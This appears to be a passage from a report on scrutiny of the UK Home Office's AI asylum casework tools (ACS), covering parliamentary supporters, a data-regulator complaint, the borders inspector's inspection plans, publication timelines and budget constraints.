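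The report's few supporters in Parliament are Ribeiro-Addy, a Labour backbencher, Wishart, of the Scottish National Party, and two Green MPs, Denyer and Siân Berry. The Guardian named Berry as a supporter. According to Open Rights Group, Ribeiro-Addy wrote in her foreword that the Home Office had not justified why vulnerable people "should bear the greatest risks". The four MPs can keep asking ministers questions, which is how much of the information about ACS came out, but they would need far more support to pass a law.

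ORG and the Public Law Project have sent their findings to the data regulator. According to Bot Mutiny, the regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell ORG how staff use the asylum tools and what training they received. If the regulator rules in ORG's favour, the Home Office may have to release more documents.

### The borders inspector

The inspector may examine the tools but hasn't committed to doing so. Alsherif, who runs ORG's work on migrants' digital rights, told WIRED that the inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspector's office said it couldn't confirm which topics it was considering, but that it knew of the concerns about AI and had already found the effectiveness of one tool to be "varied".

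The inspector's office published its plan for 2026–27 on 2 April (ICIBI, 2026). The plan lists twelve new inspections but does not include AI as a separate topic. Several inspections could still cover systems in Chiusi's report. One on how the Home Office treats children could examine age estimation, and another on the Common Travel Area, which covers journeys between Britain and Ireland, could include the cameras at Holyhead.

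By late August, ICIBI's *Current inspections* (2026) listed two live inspections, including one into how the Home Office reconsiders refusals before an appeal. Tuckett found that 74% of the refusals the Home Office withdrew at this stage in 2024 had been wrong or partly flawed. Withdrawn refusals would be a good place to look for damage from ACS. Inspectors could check whether the summary in each recent case contained the same mistake as the decision.

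If the inspector waits for his next annual plan, the public may not see any findings until 2028. His inspection of asylum casework began in June 2025, and the Home Office published the report a year later. He sent it to the Home Secretary on 5 March 2026, and ministers have committed to publishing such reports within eight weeks when Parliament is sitting. If an inspection started in April 2027 and the process took as long, the report would appear in spring 2028. But ICIBI can work outside its plans, so he could begin sooner.

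Money also limits the office's work. Tuckett's predecessor, Bolt, warned that its 2025–26 budget would no longer pay for its 30 staff and that it would have to carry out fewer inspections. He called cuts to independent scrutiny "a false economy".

Tuckett is also resetting the watchdog's relationship with the Home Office after years of tension, according to Rodgers (2026) in *Critical Friend*. He wants inspections to be more collaborative so that officials carry out recommendations quickly, and he publishes shorter, less detailed reports than his predecessors did. Quicker action is a worthwhile aim, because the department had still not introduced a service standard for asylum decisions nearly five years after an inspector first asked for one. But outsiders need detail about AI tools. A claimant's solicitor would learn much less from a short report concluding that ACS needed improvement than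 from a table of what its summaries had left out.
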